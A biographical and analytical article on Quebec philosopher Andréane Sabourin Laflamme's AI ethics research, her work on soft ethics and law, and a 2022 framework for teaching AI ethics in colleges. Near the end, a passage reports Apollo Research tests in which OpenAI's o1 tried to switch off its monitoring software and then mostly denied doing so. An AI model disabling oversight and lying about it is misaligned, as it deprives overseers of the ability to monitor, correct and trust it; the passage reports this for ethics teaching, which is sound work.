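# Andréane Sabourin Laflamme: philosophy teacher and AI ethics researcher in Quebec

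## Her career and the Quebec institutions she works with

Andréane Sabourin Laflamme is a philosophy teacher and artificial intelligence (AI) ethics researcher in Montreal. She teaches at Collège André-Laurendeau, a public college also called Cégep André-Laurendeau, and has been a doctoral candidate in law at the Université de Sherbrooke. She mainly studies the roles of ethics and law in governing AI. She co-founded LEN.IA (Laboratoire d'éthique du numérique et de l'IA), a digital and AI ethics laboratory, and she trains and advises organisations that use AI. Nearly all her published work is co-authored, most often with her college colleague Frédérick Bruneault.

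Sabourin Laflamme's main duty is to teach students in their late teens, and she writes mostly in French. Much of the literature on AI ethics, by contrast, is in English and comes from universities, companies and public bodies. A good part of her work is meant for others to use, including a definition of what a student trained in AI ethics should be able to do, teaching materials, guides for colleges and universities, and ways of assessing AI systems.

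### Philosophy in the colleges

Quebec's students finish secondary school after eleven years, a year earlier than in most of Canada, and those who continue normally attend a college before university. The public colleges are called cégeps, short for *collège d'enseignement général et professionnel*. The province opened the first of them in 1967, after the Parent Commission, a royal commission appointed in 1961, reviewed the whole education system. College counts as the first level of higher education, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Ta grande aventure au Québec débute ici*. A pre-university programme usually takes two years, and a technical programme, which can lead straight to a job, takes three.

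Both kinds of student share a core of general education. In the French-language colleges, that core includes three compulsory philosophy courses, the last of them on ethics; the English-language colleges teach humanities courses instead. A philosophy teacher in a French-language cégep therefore teaches future engineers, nurses, programmers and lawyers. Few university philosophers teach such a wide range of students, and the job suits someone who thinks that everybody who will work with AI needs some training in its ethics.

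This is a difficult audience. Contributors to Le Devoir's *Nécessaire philosophie!* (2017), a newspaper supplement in defence of the courses, credited them with developing students' critical thinking but admitted that they still have critics. Chabot, Gourdeau St-Denis and Raymond-Robidoux (2026), who study how college students read philosophy, place the courses among the *cours défis*, the ones students find hardest. AI ethics material for these courses has to work for people with little or no earlier training in philosophy.

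### Posts and training

Her public biography consists mostly of short notes accompanying her articles and talks. In May 2021, she and Bruneault published *Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle et ubiquité sociale des technologies de l'information* in the journal *tic&société*. According to her author note there, she teaches philosophy at Collège André-Laurendeau and is interested in the ethical issues that technology and law raise, especially in the digital revolution.

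By February 2022 she was also affiliated with the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). *Former à l'éthique de l'IA en enseignement supérieur* (Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux, 2022), the competency framework for teaching AI ethics, lists her under both her college and UQAM. It lists her two co-authors under UQAM's media school, the École des médias, but gives no department or title for her, so it is unclear whether she was a student, a lecturer or a research associate there.

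From 2023, Sabourin Laflamme's university affiliation is the Université de Sherbrooke instead of UQAM. Sherbrooke is the only affiliation listed on *Repenser la question sociale en éthique de l'IA* (2023), her abstract for a philosophy congress and one of the few pieces she has signed alone. In her slides for a talk on AI and equity in higher education, *IA et EDI en enseignement supérieur*, she introduced herself as a philosophy teacher and a doctoral student in Sherbrooke's Faculty of Law. The slides are undated, but one of the images in them dates from 14 April 2023.

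The fullest account of her career is the biographical note in *Action IA* (2024), a collective report by participants in an event held on 4 June 2024 at the Montreal premises of Ubisoft La Forge, the research arm of a video game company. Lesly Nzeusseu Kouamou, Nicolas Martin and Pierrich Plusquellec edited the report. The note describes her as a philosophy teacher at Collège André-Laurendeau, a doctoral candidate in law at Sherbrooke, a co-founder of LEN.IA, and a trainer and consultant in AI ethics for various organisations. Her talk at the event, to nearly a hundred people from industry, universities and public bodies, gives some idea of why a philosopher would study law. She said that AI law was taking shape slowly, and that ethics would still be needed once the legal framework was finished, since people would have to judge which lawful developments were desirable.

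She was still teaching at the college in April 2025, when she spoke at Université Laval's *Demi-journée sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) about the possibilities and ethical issues of AI in higher education. In January 2026, the *Guide pratique pour un usage équitable et inclusif de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (Boivin, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault, 2026) listed both the college and Sherbrooke as her affiliations.

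That last affiliation does not show whether she has finished her doctorate. She could still be working on her thesis, have just defended it or hold a later post. None of these notes gives a thesis title, a supervisor or an enrolment date, and none mentions the earlier degrees she presumably holds.

The founding of LEN.IA is hard to date for a similar reason. The laboratory existed by June 2024, when she described its research and its work with organisations. Its absence from her 2021 author note and the title page of the 2022 framework is only weak evidence that it was founded later, because it is also absent from the title page of the January 2026 guide. LEN.IA is separate from Algora Lab. *Action IA* mentions Algora Lab only as co-publisher, with Quebec's financial regulator, of a report on AI in finance, and does not connect it to her.

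### Frédérick Bruneault

Bruneault teaches philosophy at the same college and is also a *professeur associé* (associate professor) at UQAM's École des médias. In 2021 he was part of a research group there on information and everyday surveillance, which belonged to a larger interuniversity centre for the study of communication and society. He specialises in fundamental ethics, the study of the moral theories behind particular judgements, and applies it to technological change. Sabourin Laflamme's stated interest in law allows the pair to cover more than either ethics or law could alone. André Mondoux, the third author of the 2022 framework, also comes from the École des médias, which helps to explain why their work treats AI as part of media and society as much as a technical product.

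Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault worked together from at least 2021 to 2026. Bruneault is listed first on the 2021 article, the 2022 framework and a June 2024 teaching kit. On the 2026 guide, Jacob Boivin, of the École des médias, is listed first, followed by Sabourin Laflamme and then Bruneault. She is also listed before Bruneault, fourth of seven, on an article about AI skills in industry whose first author is Camille Zinopoulos. The names on the framework and the guide are not in alphabetical order, so their order probably reflects who led the work, but it doesn't show who thought of a given argument.

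*Vers des environnements propices à la formation de citoyennes et citoyens numériques* (2023) lists Bruneault as principal investigator, Mondoux as co-researcher and Sabourin Laflamme as one of four collaborators. The other three collaborators came from other colleges. Quebec's education ministry and its research fund for society and culture supported the project. The team began with metadata from cégep students' mobile devices, which showed which applications they used and how often they received notifications. It then built interactive kiosks on subjects including password security, TikTok's recommendations, filter bubbles (the narrowing of what people see online to what they already like), disinformation and the data that video games collect.

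Bruneault and colleagues concluded that the activities made participants more competent and confident about computer security and about the ethical and political issues. Their summary contains no measurements, so readers cannot tell how large the gain was or whether it lasted. The researchers looked at what students did with their phones before deciding what to teach them about digital life. They argued that colleges should make such training a permanent part of their programmes.

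### The Montreal Declaration and Obvia

These projects developed in Montreal, where interest in the ethics of AI began early. On 4 December 2018 the Université de Montréal, with support from the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, published the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. Its ten principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. The principles are not legally binding, and organisations sign up to them voluntarily.

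Over a year of deliberations and public events, the organisers brought together hundreds of citizens, academic experts and decision-makers to work out the Declaration's principles and 62 sub-principles. Antoine Congost, who works at IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium, described this history at the June 2024 industry day. He had earlier worked on putting the Declaration into practice.

He also gave the audience a fairly frank account, recorded in *Action IA*, of how the Declaration had fared. Most signatory organisations still found it relevant. A Montreal hospital centre had used it to build an online guide for health entrepreneurs, and the Declaration's scientific team had contributed to standards at the OECD and UNESCO. Signing also helped organisations attract talent, funding and partners. Yet few signatories reported any internal change. Some found the principles too theoretical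 to apply, and many saw ethics as a brake on competitiveness. They asked for training and help with interpretation. Congost's summary has no survey figures, but he was not a critic of the Declaration, which makes the admission more credible.

Sabourin Laflamme also made this complaint, about the field as a whole. She said people around the world had published several hundred charters, declarations and codes on AI, with limited effect so far. She presented LEN.IA as an attempt to help AI ethics move from principles to practice. If Congost was right about what the signatories lacked, the laboratory's training and assessment work is aimed at a need they had expressed themselves, whether or not it meets that need.

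Obvia, which is now involved in much of this activity in Quebec, organised the day. Obvia, in full the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, is a research network that began in 2019 at the initiative of the Fonds de recherche du Québec. It brings together 23 post-secondary institutions under the leadership of Université Laval, in Quebec City, according to Obvia's *Our mission*. The Fonds renewed its grant in 2023, with $15 million for the years to 2028, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023).

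Obvia funds research projects and scholarships, and groups its researchers under seven themes, including education, law and cybersecurity, health, and "ethics, governance and democracy". It shares a funder and people with the Montreal Declaration. Its executive director, Lyse Langlois, sat on the Declaration's scientific committee, according to Université Laval's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*.

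Sabourin Laflamme's dealings with Obvia go back at least to the 2022 framework. Bruneault and colleagues interviewed Langlois while preparing it and presented a draft at a workshop of Obvia's researchers in ethics, governance and democracy, though the funding came from the Pôle montréalais d'enseignement supérieur en intelligence artificielle, a hub for AI education in Montreal's colleges and universities. The article on AI skills in industry is part of *IndustrIA*, a project presented on Obvia's website that studies how workers' digital literacy affects their acceptance of AI and their understanding of its ethical issues.

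In September 2025, Academica reported in *Three QC institutions join inter-university network focused on AI, digital technology* (2025) that Cégep André-Laurendeau itself had joined Obvia, together with another college and Université TÉLUQ, a distance-learning university. In its own announcement, Obvia described Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault as "particularly active in the Observatory's initiatives" but did not call them members, a word it used for researchers at TÉLUQ.

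Teachers do not automatically become members of Obvia when their college joins. Under Obvia's *Règles de régie interne* (2024), each researcher applies separately, with a short curriculum vitae and the sponsorship of a regular member. The scientific committee decides on the application and grants a renewable status for up to two years. Regular and associate members need a doctorate. A college teacher who does not qualify for either category may still join as a *membre chercheur collégial* if their teaching or research relates to the network's work and they intend to take part in its activities.

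Sabourin Laflamme seems to qualify on those terms, whatever the state of her thesis. Teaching at a cégep doesn't rule out a senior role either. Obvia has appointed Emmanuelle Marceau, who teaches philosophy at Cégep du Vieux Montréal and also teaches at the Université de Montréal's School of Public Health, to co-lead its ethics, governance and democracy theme. Judging by Obvia's announcement, though, Sabourin Laflamme is an active collaborator whose college belongs to the network, rather than a member herself.

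## Papers on AI ethics, law and society, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault wrote several theoretical papers on what kind of ethics could guide the use of AI. They first proposed the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics as a basis for AI ethics. By 2023 they were drawing mainly on American pragmatism, the tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, which treats ethics as inquiry into concrete problems. The two approaches are harder to reconcile than Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault suggested.

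### Information ethics as a basis for AI ethics

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme opened their 2021 article in *tic&société* by criticizing the way AI ethics is divided by field. Engineers, developers and marketers take up the questions that arise in their own work. They thought this was better than ignoring ethics, but that it left out what the fields have in common. A bank may have sound rules for credit scoring, and a hospital for diagnostic software, while nobody considers how relying on such systems changes society. They also found much of the writing unclear, because contributors confused professional codes, practical dilemmas and general moral theory, and borrowed from moral theories that could contradict one another. Their English overview from the same year makes the same argument.

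They classified positions on AI ethics with the formula P = E + T, in which a position (P) combines an ethical theory (E) with a view of what technology is (T). They argued that T explains most of the disagreement. At one extreme is substantialism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people decide. The debate is then about whether a future superintelligence will destroy humanity or free it from its limits. At the other extreme is instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral tool and only its uses can be good or bad. The aim is then to prevent misuse, and individuals bear much of the responsibility for protecting themselves, by giving or refusing consent. Few people hold either view in its pure form, so they placed most positions between the two, with the Montreal Declaration leaning towards instrumentalism.

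They argued that both camps assume the classical theories, which judge conduct by duties, consequences or virtues, apply to AI as they stand. They called this "ethics as usual", after "business as usual", and set three conditions for an adequate AI ethics. It should avoid both extremes while being realistic about what AI can do, place AI in its social and political setting, and rework the classical theories. Several recent writers met the first condition, and many of those also met the second, but few had attempted the third. They concluded that Floridi met all three.

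The argument's most important step, the claim that the classical theories are limited, is also its least supported. The authors described these limits as well known and chose not to go over them. Yet a consequentialist can accept everything they said about AI's effects on society and count those effects among the consequences. They also assumed that general AI was not a prospect for the near future, which was easier to believe in 2021 than in late 2026, when general-purpose models do skilled work in many fields.

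Floridi's theory starts from whoever or whatever an action affects, whereas classical theories start from the agent or the act. He regards everything that exists as an informational entity in one shared environment, the infosphere. Good actions help these entities flourish, and bad ones cause what he calls entropy, or informational damage or disorganisation. He gives four principles: not causing entropy, preventing it, removing it, and promoting flourishing. They can be applied to anything from a single person to whole societies and later generations. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme hoped to use this theory to include the social questions that the usual approach to ethics neglects.

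Privacy is their best example. For Floridi, data about a person are part of who that person is, so misusing them is closer to kidnapping than to theft, as it is often described. This helps explain why a ticked consent box may not settle the matter, since people cannot sell themselves as they can their property.

The theory's widest claim, that everything that exists has some moral worth, is also the easiest to attack. It implies that even a spam email has moral worth, and it is hard to see why anyone should owe a spam email anything. A critic can reply that information matters only because people or animals depend on it. Floridi kept the claim modest, writing in 2002 that the intrinsic value of information objects was "possibly quite minimal", as *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) recounts. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme similarly called this value non-absolute and left room for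 a special, perhaps absolute, status for human beings, who understand the information they handle. This removes most of the absurdity but also much of the theory's novelty, because human interests will then decide nearly every real case, as they did before.

They left other objections unanswered and named none of Floridi's critics. Informational flourishing has no agreed measure, so one assessor could say a recommendation algorithm enriches its users' world while another says it degrades that world. The four principles also don't show how to compare losses. For example, deleting a set of medical records may protect the patients but destroy a resource for research. The authors offered no method for weighing such cases.

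### What law can do, and what soft ethics adds

In their 2022 *Communitas* article *Droit et soft ethics dans l'encadrement normatif de l'IA*, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault turned from the basis of AI ethics to its relationship with law. They used Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics comes before law and involves debating which principles legislation should follow and whether existing laws are morally acceptable. Soft ethics comes after law and covers what people should do beyond what the law requires. It involves asking whether a particular AI system is desirable, even if it is legal.

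They argue for soft ethics by pointing to the limits of law. Contract law, civil liability, privacy law and human rights law all apply to AI, but legislators wrote much of this law before AI was in common use. Democratic law-making is slow compared with the development of AI. Even good legislation only establishes what is legal, and gives little help in choosing among legal options. They added that the AI bills then before European and Canadian legislators would probably impose strict assessments only on high-risk systems, leaving out the great majority.

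An ethics team can examine a new system before any legislature has discussed it, but nobody can enforce the team's conclusions. Published principles are often too abstract to apply, and companies can use them for public relations, a practice known as ethics washing. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault cited research which found that corporate ethics codes have almost no effect unless an organisation builds them into its culture and defines them in practice.

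The authors argued against trying to solve both problems by writing ethics into law. They relied on Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who holds that ethics is both more and less than law. It is more because moral questions extend well beyond legal ones, and a democratic state should leave its citizens free to form their own moral judgements. A complete merger of ethics and law would be totalitarian. Ethics is also less than law because it cannot provide the stability and predictability that people need from legal rules.

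Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault placed ethics and law within normative pluralism, the view that the state is only one of several sources of rules that guide behaviour. On this view, a professional code or a technical design can matter as much as a statute if it changes what people do, so ethics does not need to become law to matter. This is a useful way to study effects, but it can make ethics and law look more equal than they are, because a company can drop its own ethics code but not a statute. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault accepted this in substance, since they called law essential and irreplaceable.

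### Pragmatism and the assessment of AI systems

Soft ethics needs a method if it is to work alongside law, and they chose pragmatism. They described pragmatism by three traits, following the philosopher Jozef Keulartz and colleagues.

Pragmatists reject any single foundation for ethics. Peirce held that all knowledge is open to revision, and the authors concluded that no one moral principle can ground all the others. One use of AI that worried them was software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Someone who cares only about preventing crime will want the most accurate tool, while someone who cares only about equal treatment may reject the software altogether. A pragmatist takes both concerns seriously and adjusts their weight as evidence about the software comes in.

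They also reject rigid divisions, such as those between the individual and society or technology and society. These distinctions help people think, but each side shapes the other. A video recommendation algorithm, for example, learns from what people watch and then influences what they watch next. An assessor who studied only the software or only its users would miss how each changes the other.

The last trait is rejecting blanket scepticism. People can question any belief, but not all of their beliefs at once, and they need a particular reason to doubt. If a cancer-screening system misses more tumours in one group of patients, doctors have good reason to question its accuracy, and perhaps the fairness standard the hospital used to approve it, but not to conclude that all moral standards are arbitrary.

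The first of these traits fits poorly with the 2021 article, in which the authors called information ethics the necessary anchor for a complete AI ethics, because a necessary anchor sounds much like a foundation. In 2022 they described Floridi as largely a pragmatist himself, but they did not explain how his theory could be both necessary and open to revision. It is easier to treat information ethics as one tool among several, and their later work, which relies less on Floridi, is consistent with that reading.

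They then considered how people assess technologies in practice. Federica Lucivero, a philosopher of technology, had distinguished assessments of a technology's risks and effects from assessments that apply moral principles to it. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault also classified assessments by who does them, which gave four types.

| Who assesses | What they work on | Main strength | Main weakness |
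|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Risks and effects | Precise analysis for public policy | Unexamined values, and no public voice |
| The public and affected groups | Risks and effects | A wider range of people and experience | May show only that people accept a technology, not that they should |
| The public and affected groups | Principles and charters | Open discussion of values | Little attention to actual uses, and principles that may conflict |
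| Experts | Principles and charters | Careful moral reasoning | Can become too abstract to help with a real case |

The authors wanted assessors to take a middle approach that combines technical and philosophical expertise, the participation of affected people, and explicit moral reasons applied to a particular use. Their example was Z-Inspection, in which an interdisciplinary team assesses whether a particular AI system is trustworthy. They left the details of how to combine these elements for later research. That is a large gap, because experts and affected people may disagree, and they gave no way to decide whose judgement should prevail.

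### The social conditions of moral action

At a computer ethics conference in Chicago, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault (2023) argued in *Including a Social Perspective In AI Ethics* that modern moral theories concentrate on what an individual should intend or do and pay little attention to the conditions that make good action possible. They called this a social deficit. In AI ethics, it becomes a sociotechnical deficit when people treat technology as a neutral tool, separate from the society that produces it.

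The authors also argued that many people design, sell and deploy an AI system, so no single agent is responsible for all its effects. The companies that make AI have far more power than the people who use it, and they work under commercial pressure. An organisation may therefore sign a list of sound principles without having any structure for carrying them out. The authors concluded that ethicists should study these obstacles to acting well as part of ethics, along with the principles.

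Sabourin Laflamme made the same case that year in a solo talk at a philosophy congress. The obstacles she named included the logic of the free market and the ideology of surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. She took Dewey as her model because he saw ethics as a social undertaking.

The authors took their method for such an ethics from pragmatism. Peirce held that people settle their beliefs in four ways: by clinging to what they already think, deferring to authority, reasoning from first principles, or testing their ideas against experience. He thought testing was the most reliable, and Dewey stressed that people do it together. The authors combined pragmatism with critical theory, a tradition that studies how social arrangements sustain domination. They drew on the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who holds that technical designs reflect choices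 among competing interests and that people could choose differently. They also borrowed the term "situated ethics", which Zacklad and Rouvroy use in *L'éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* for an approach that begins with everyday uses of AI and does not separate values from facts.

If a police force wanted to buy facial recognition software, for example, an assessor using an ethics centred on the individual would ask whether the developers and officers are behaving properly. An assessor following the authors' approach would also ask who profits from the software, which neighbourhoods the police would watch most, and whether residents of those neighbourhoods had any part in the decision. Those residents would join the deliberation, which would continue after the purchase. The remedy might be a different contract or a new law, and have little to do with any one programmer's conduct.

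Their criticism of earlier ethics is too broad, though. They praised John Rawls and Martha Nussbaum for bringing social conditions into moral philosophy, but Rawls drew heavily on Kant, and Nussbaum on Aristotle, so philosophers can evidently account for social conditions from within the classical traditions. Their practical proposal also lacks a worked example. A company can consult marginalised groups and then ignore them, and the authors did not explain who would have the authority to stop it. They mentioned that some critical theorists had criticised pragmatism but did not respond to those criticisms.

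### Have the charters worked, and will law replace ethics?

At the June 2024 industry day, Sabourin Laflamme presented two of these conclusions, that hundreds of charters had had limited effect and that AI law would not make ethics obsolete. The best local evidence on the charters comes from Antoine Congost, who described the same day how little the Montreal Declaration's signatories had changed.

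His account fits the 2022 analysis well, which warned that charters drawn up through public deliberation tend to say too little about actual uses. Signatories complained of exactly that. According to *Action IA*, Congost described the Declaration's concrete effect as limited, or at least difficult to assess. He also pointed to some uses of it: Obvia published a set of questions to help professionals think through the ethics of their systems, and Mila, a Montreal AI research institute, drew on the Declaration for its own charter. This evidence covers one declaration out of hundreds and is largely what organisations reported about themselves. It supports the conclusion that the effect was limited, but cannot show how limited it was.

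Congost's explanation is harder to reconcile with her position. He thought incentives such as regulation and certification were still too rare in an industry that values accumulating personal data. If he is right, voluntary ethics works best when binding rules push organisations towards it. Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault had hoped soft ethics could be a safeguard where adequate law was missing, but organisations have the least reason to follow it there.

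Her claim that law will not make ethics obsolete is true almost by definition. A school could legally buy a chatbot that would be bad for its pupils, so someone still has to judge whether it would be. But there is no guarantee that anyone will act on the answer.

In 2022, Sabourin Laflamme and Bruneault gave a fair account of a stronger objection to voluntary ethics. Critics argue that companies prefer flexible self-regulation to binding rules. When companies publish principles and set up ethics boards, legislators may believe that the problem is in hand and put off reform, even as AI systems violate people's rights. On this view, ethics is harmful because it takes the place of binding rules that would have worked better. They replied that companies had misused ethics and that ethics, properly understood, does not compete with law. But this reply is about what ethics should be, and the critics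 are describing what happens in politics, where a sincere ethical assessment could delay legislation just as an insincere one could.

The European Union's experience gives some support to the authors' view, because ethical principles there came before binding law. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the Commission included two of their principles, transparency and human oversight, in the AI Act it proposed in 2021. The EU adopted the act in 2024, and the Commission gained powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. Nobody can tell from this one case whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines.

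Canada has moved more slowly. The federal government proposed a general AI law in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. In June 2026 it introduced an AI strategy, a bill to keep children under 16 off social media and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). Neither bill is a general AI law. The privacy bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for handling children's data (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026).

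Even if Parliament passes the bill, its rules on surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set prices, are unlikely to apply before 2028, according to The Canadian Press (*Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028*, 2026). The government also plans a powerful regulator for online safety and privacy, which some experts have praised and others distrust (Global News, *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*, 2026). In *Canada rewrites the rules on AI privacy with Bill C-36*, Wallis (2026) called the privacy bill a first step.

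Quebec regulates AI mainly through its privacy law, which it reformed in 2021. Since September 2023, a business that uses someone's personal information to make a fully automated decision about them has had to tell them so and, on request, explain the main reasons for the decision. The rule helps people challenge a decision, but it does not address whether the business should have automated it.

The Montreal Declaration has existed since 2018 without a general Canadian AI law to follow it. This is weak evidence for critics of voluntary ethics, who would expect such a delay, because C-27 lapsed with the parliamentary session and not because a charter had made it seem unnecessary. The delay does make soft ethics more important in practice, since a Montreal company with a lawful but doubtful AI system must obey privacy and human rights law but is otherwise largely left to its own judgement.

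## The 2022 framework for teaching AI ethics

Where the law leaves decisions to organisations, much depends on the judgement of the people who work in them. In February 2022 Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux published a competency framework for training such people in colleges and universities. It defines what students should be able to do after studying AI ethics, whatever their main subject.

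### How the authors made it

By 2022 AI ethics was a recognised branch of applied ethics, like bioethics, but teachers did not agree on what a course in it should contain. Health, computing, law and management departments each taught their own version, largely independently. Research on AI in education also rarely discussed ethics. In slides for a talk, Simon Collin quoted a 2019 review that found critical reflection on ethics in only two of 146 articles.

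Bruneault and colleagues first reviewed the literature on the teaching of AI ethics, the teaching of technology ethics more broadly, AI ethics itself, ethical competency, and competency-based education. They covered this many topics because so little had been written on teaching AI ethics in particular. They and two research assistants then searched the websites of Quebec's colleges and universities for AI ethics courses and collected course outlines. They found few courses, many of them recent, and the teaching methods varied widely.

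Next they interviewed 26 people about what such a course should achieve, including the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, whose work they would use in 2023, and Allison Marchildon, who co-wrote the definition of ethical competency they adopted. Most of the others were university researchers in philosophy, law, computing or public health. Only one of the 26 was affiliated with a college. They therefore heard more about what specialists want taught than about what teenagers in a compulsory course can learn, although two of the authors knew such students from their own teaching.

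Finally, they presented a draft at two workshops, one with Éductive, an organisation that supports the use of technology in college teaching, and the other with Obvia's ethics researchers. They did not report what they changed as a result of either workshop.

### What ethical competency means

The 2022 framework rejects three common definitions of ethical competency, drawing on a 2019 doctoral thesis by Boudreau at the Université de Sherbrooke. The first equates it with knowing ethical theories, but a student may explain Kant perfectly in an exam and still not notice that a company's hiring software screens out older applicants. The second equates it with obeying rules, which doesn't help when the rules are wrong or don't cover the situation. The third equates it with absorbing the duties of a profession, but a nurse may do this faithfully and still not know what to do when a hospital buys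 a triage system that nobody had imagined when the nursing code was written.

Bruneault and colleagues considered each of these incomplete. In keeping with their pragmatism, they wanted a definition that combined all three and also included questioning whether the rules themselves are valid.

The framework's definition of ethical competency comes from *Former à l'éthique en organisation* (2017) by Lacroix, Marchildon and Bégin. An ethically competent person can act autonomously and responsibly in ethical situations by deliberately drawing on suitable internal and external resources. Internal resources include knowledge and the will to act well, and external ones are social, such as colleagues and shared norms. The action must be voluntary, so someone who does the right thing by accident has not shown competency. For AI ethics, the framework adds only that the situations involve AI systems.

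Lacroix and colleagues divided this competency into three components: noticing that a situation raises an ethical question, reasoning about it, and dealing with the other people involved. In Dewey's terms, noticing begins when something disturbs the normal course of action, but people can work beside a harmful system for years without feeling any disturbance. Reasoning covers understanding the problem and finding a response, which may have to be inventive. Dealing with others involves attending to how they experience the situation, deliberating with them, and answering for one's actions. The three components work together, since people often notice a problem only because somebody else is upset by it.

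### The grid

Bruneault and colleagues then identified four fields in which people dealing with AI need this competency. They combined each field with each of the three components to get twelve dimensions, summarised below.

| Field | Noticing an ethical situation | Reasoning about it | Deliberating with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical aspects | Spot where the way a system works raises ethical issues | Use technical knowledge to evaluate the system critically | Explain one's view of the system, consider other people's and look for solutions |
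| Moral dilemmas | Detect the dilemma, knowing that people hold different moral views | Analyse it with the concepts and theories of moral philosophy | Test one's position against those of the people concerned and discuss what to do |
| Sociotechnical context | Spot problems in the social setting where people design and use the system | Assess the political, social, economic, cultural and environmental issues | Discuss different perspectives and anticipate how possible actions would affect society |
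| Other normative frameworks | Identify the relevant laws, charters and professional codes | Apply them, judge their relevance and find tensions between them | Explain which norms one puts first, consider other people's priorities and look for solutions |

The authors illustrated the field of moral dilemmas with Alerte-Covid, the Canadian app that told people when they had been near someone with COVID-19. They pointed to the tension between privacy, consent and safety but did not develop the example further. A hypothetical case can show how the whole grid might work. In 2020, a warehouse company wants all its employees to install the app, and a student on a work placement there has to respond.

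The student would first explain how the app worked. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and the app later warned users whose phones had been close to an infected person's for long enough. Because Bluetooth passes through thin walls, some warnings would be false. The student could also reassure colleagues that the app did not record their location. A careful student might object that the app needed hardly any AI, which makes it an odd example for an AI ethics course.

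When considering the moral dilemma, the student might notice that employees who risk losing their jobs cannot freely consent. A consequentialist would ask how many infections the rule would prevent, while a follower of Kant might object to the coercion regardless of the number. The student would then have to test their position against other people's views, perhaps those of a colleague who opposes the rule and another who lives with a sick parent.

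The social setting raises other problems. Some employees may not own a recent enough phone, and those without sick pay would lose wages each time they had to stay home because of the app. The student would look up Quebec's privacy law and the Montreal Declaration, and might find that the law allowed a practice that fit poorly with the Declaration's principle of respect for autonomy. After discussing this, the employees and the company might agree on voluntary use with paid leave.

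Working through the grid raises the question of sick pay, which someone thinking only about privacy would probably miss. But the grid includes no method for weighing the considerations against each other, so two students could complete all twelve dimensions and reach opposite conclusions about the warehouse. Bruneault and colleagues would accept this because, as pragmatists, they did not want one principle to settle every case. Teachers still have little guidance on how to judge whether a thorough answer is also a good one.

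The skills listed in the framework also do not match its definition of ethical competency. To make the fields more precise, the authors added eleven "elements of competency", such as comparing moral theories, identifying professional obligations and placing AI issues in their political context. A student can do all eleven in an essay, so a teacher who graded by this list would mostly be testing knowledge and analysis, although the authors had argued that ethical competency is more than that. They also set no levels of achievement, which leaves each college or graduate school to decide how much to expect.

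### Hypothetical questions and present harms

In their account of the technical field, the authors warned against judging AI on the basis of a poor understanding of how it works, or of extrapolations out of step with the current technology. They thought this may lead people to prioritize very hypothetical questions, which distract from the real problems of existing systems. They gave no examples, but may have had in mind the debate about whether a superintelligence will destroy or liberate humanity, which Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme had described critically the year before.

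Course time is limited, and many students will encounter a biased or intrusive AI system in their first job. Teachers who spend that time on speculation may leave students unprepared. People who misunderstand how AI works may also fear the wrong things and overlook harms that are already happening.

The case for preparing early for advanced AI is mainly about timing, because researchers need years to develop ways of controlling powerful systems, and governments need years to write laws and train people to enforce them. If AI improves faster than that, a society that waits for clear evidence of harm will start too late. Preparation wastes some effort if the danger never arrives, but being unprepared for a real one could be disastrous and hard to reverse. On this view, a problem can deserve attention now even if no existing system causes it.

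Some of these problems are no longer hypothetical. Meinke, Schoen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, described staged tests of AI agents in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They told the agents to pursue a goal above all else. In some runs, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off the software monitoring it, and it mostly kept denying this when the testers questioned it. The tests show that a system can behave this way, but they do not measure how often it would do so in ordinary use. Even so, many teachers in early 2022 would have thought such a case too speculative for a first course in AI ethics.

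Bruneault and colleagues accepted that ethical assessment has to consider the future, and they counted as real the problems that people could anticipate from recent developments. They also said that a competent person must keep updating their technical knowledge. A teacher who followed that advice would now include AI agents in the course, and the grid would suit the subject well. Students could ask why an agent would switch off its own monitoring to reach a goal, and who should be responsible for the result.

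Their advice is less useful for deciding what to prepare for. They judged a problem by how close it was to existing technology, without considering how severe the harm could be or how long it would take to prepare. Their examples were YouTube's recommendations, the contact-tracing app and predictive policing. None of these involves a system carrying out a long task by itself, so a course built only on them would soon have been out of date.

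Sabourin Laflamme published this passage with two co-authors nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what she thinks about large-scale AI risk today.

### From the framework to the colleges

The authors meant programme directors, teachers and educational advisers to adapt the framework to their own courses, and thought companies and the civil service could use it too. *How to teach AI ethics* (Sabourin Laflamme & Bruneault, 2022), published that autumn in the college network journal *Pédagogie collégiale*, applied the pragmatist account of ethical competency to AI. Sabourin Laflamme, the first author, and Bruneault argued that most college graduates would eventually face ethical issues with AI at work, in further study or in their private lives. The journal published the article in French and English.

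Bruneault also prepared a talk on the framework for the University of Tübingen in Germany. In June 2024 he and Sabourin Laflamme followed up the framework with a teaching kit, which they released as a preprint on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share their work. Their 2026 guide with Jacob Boivin is about generative AI.

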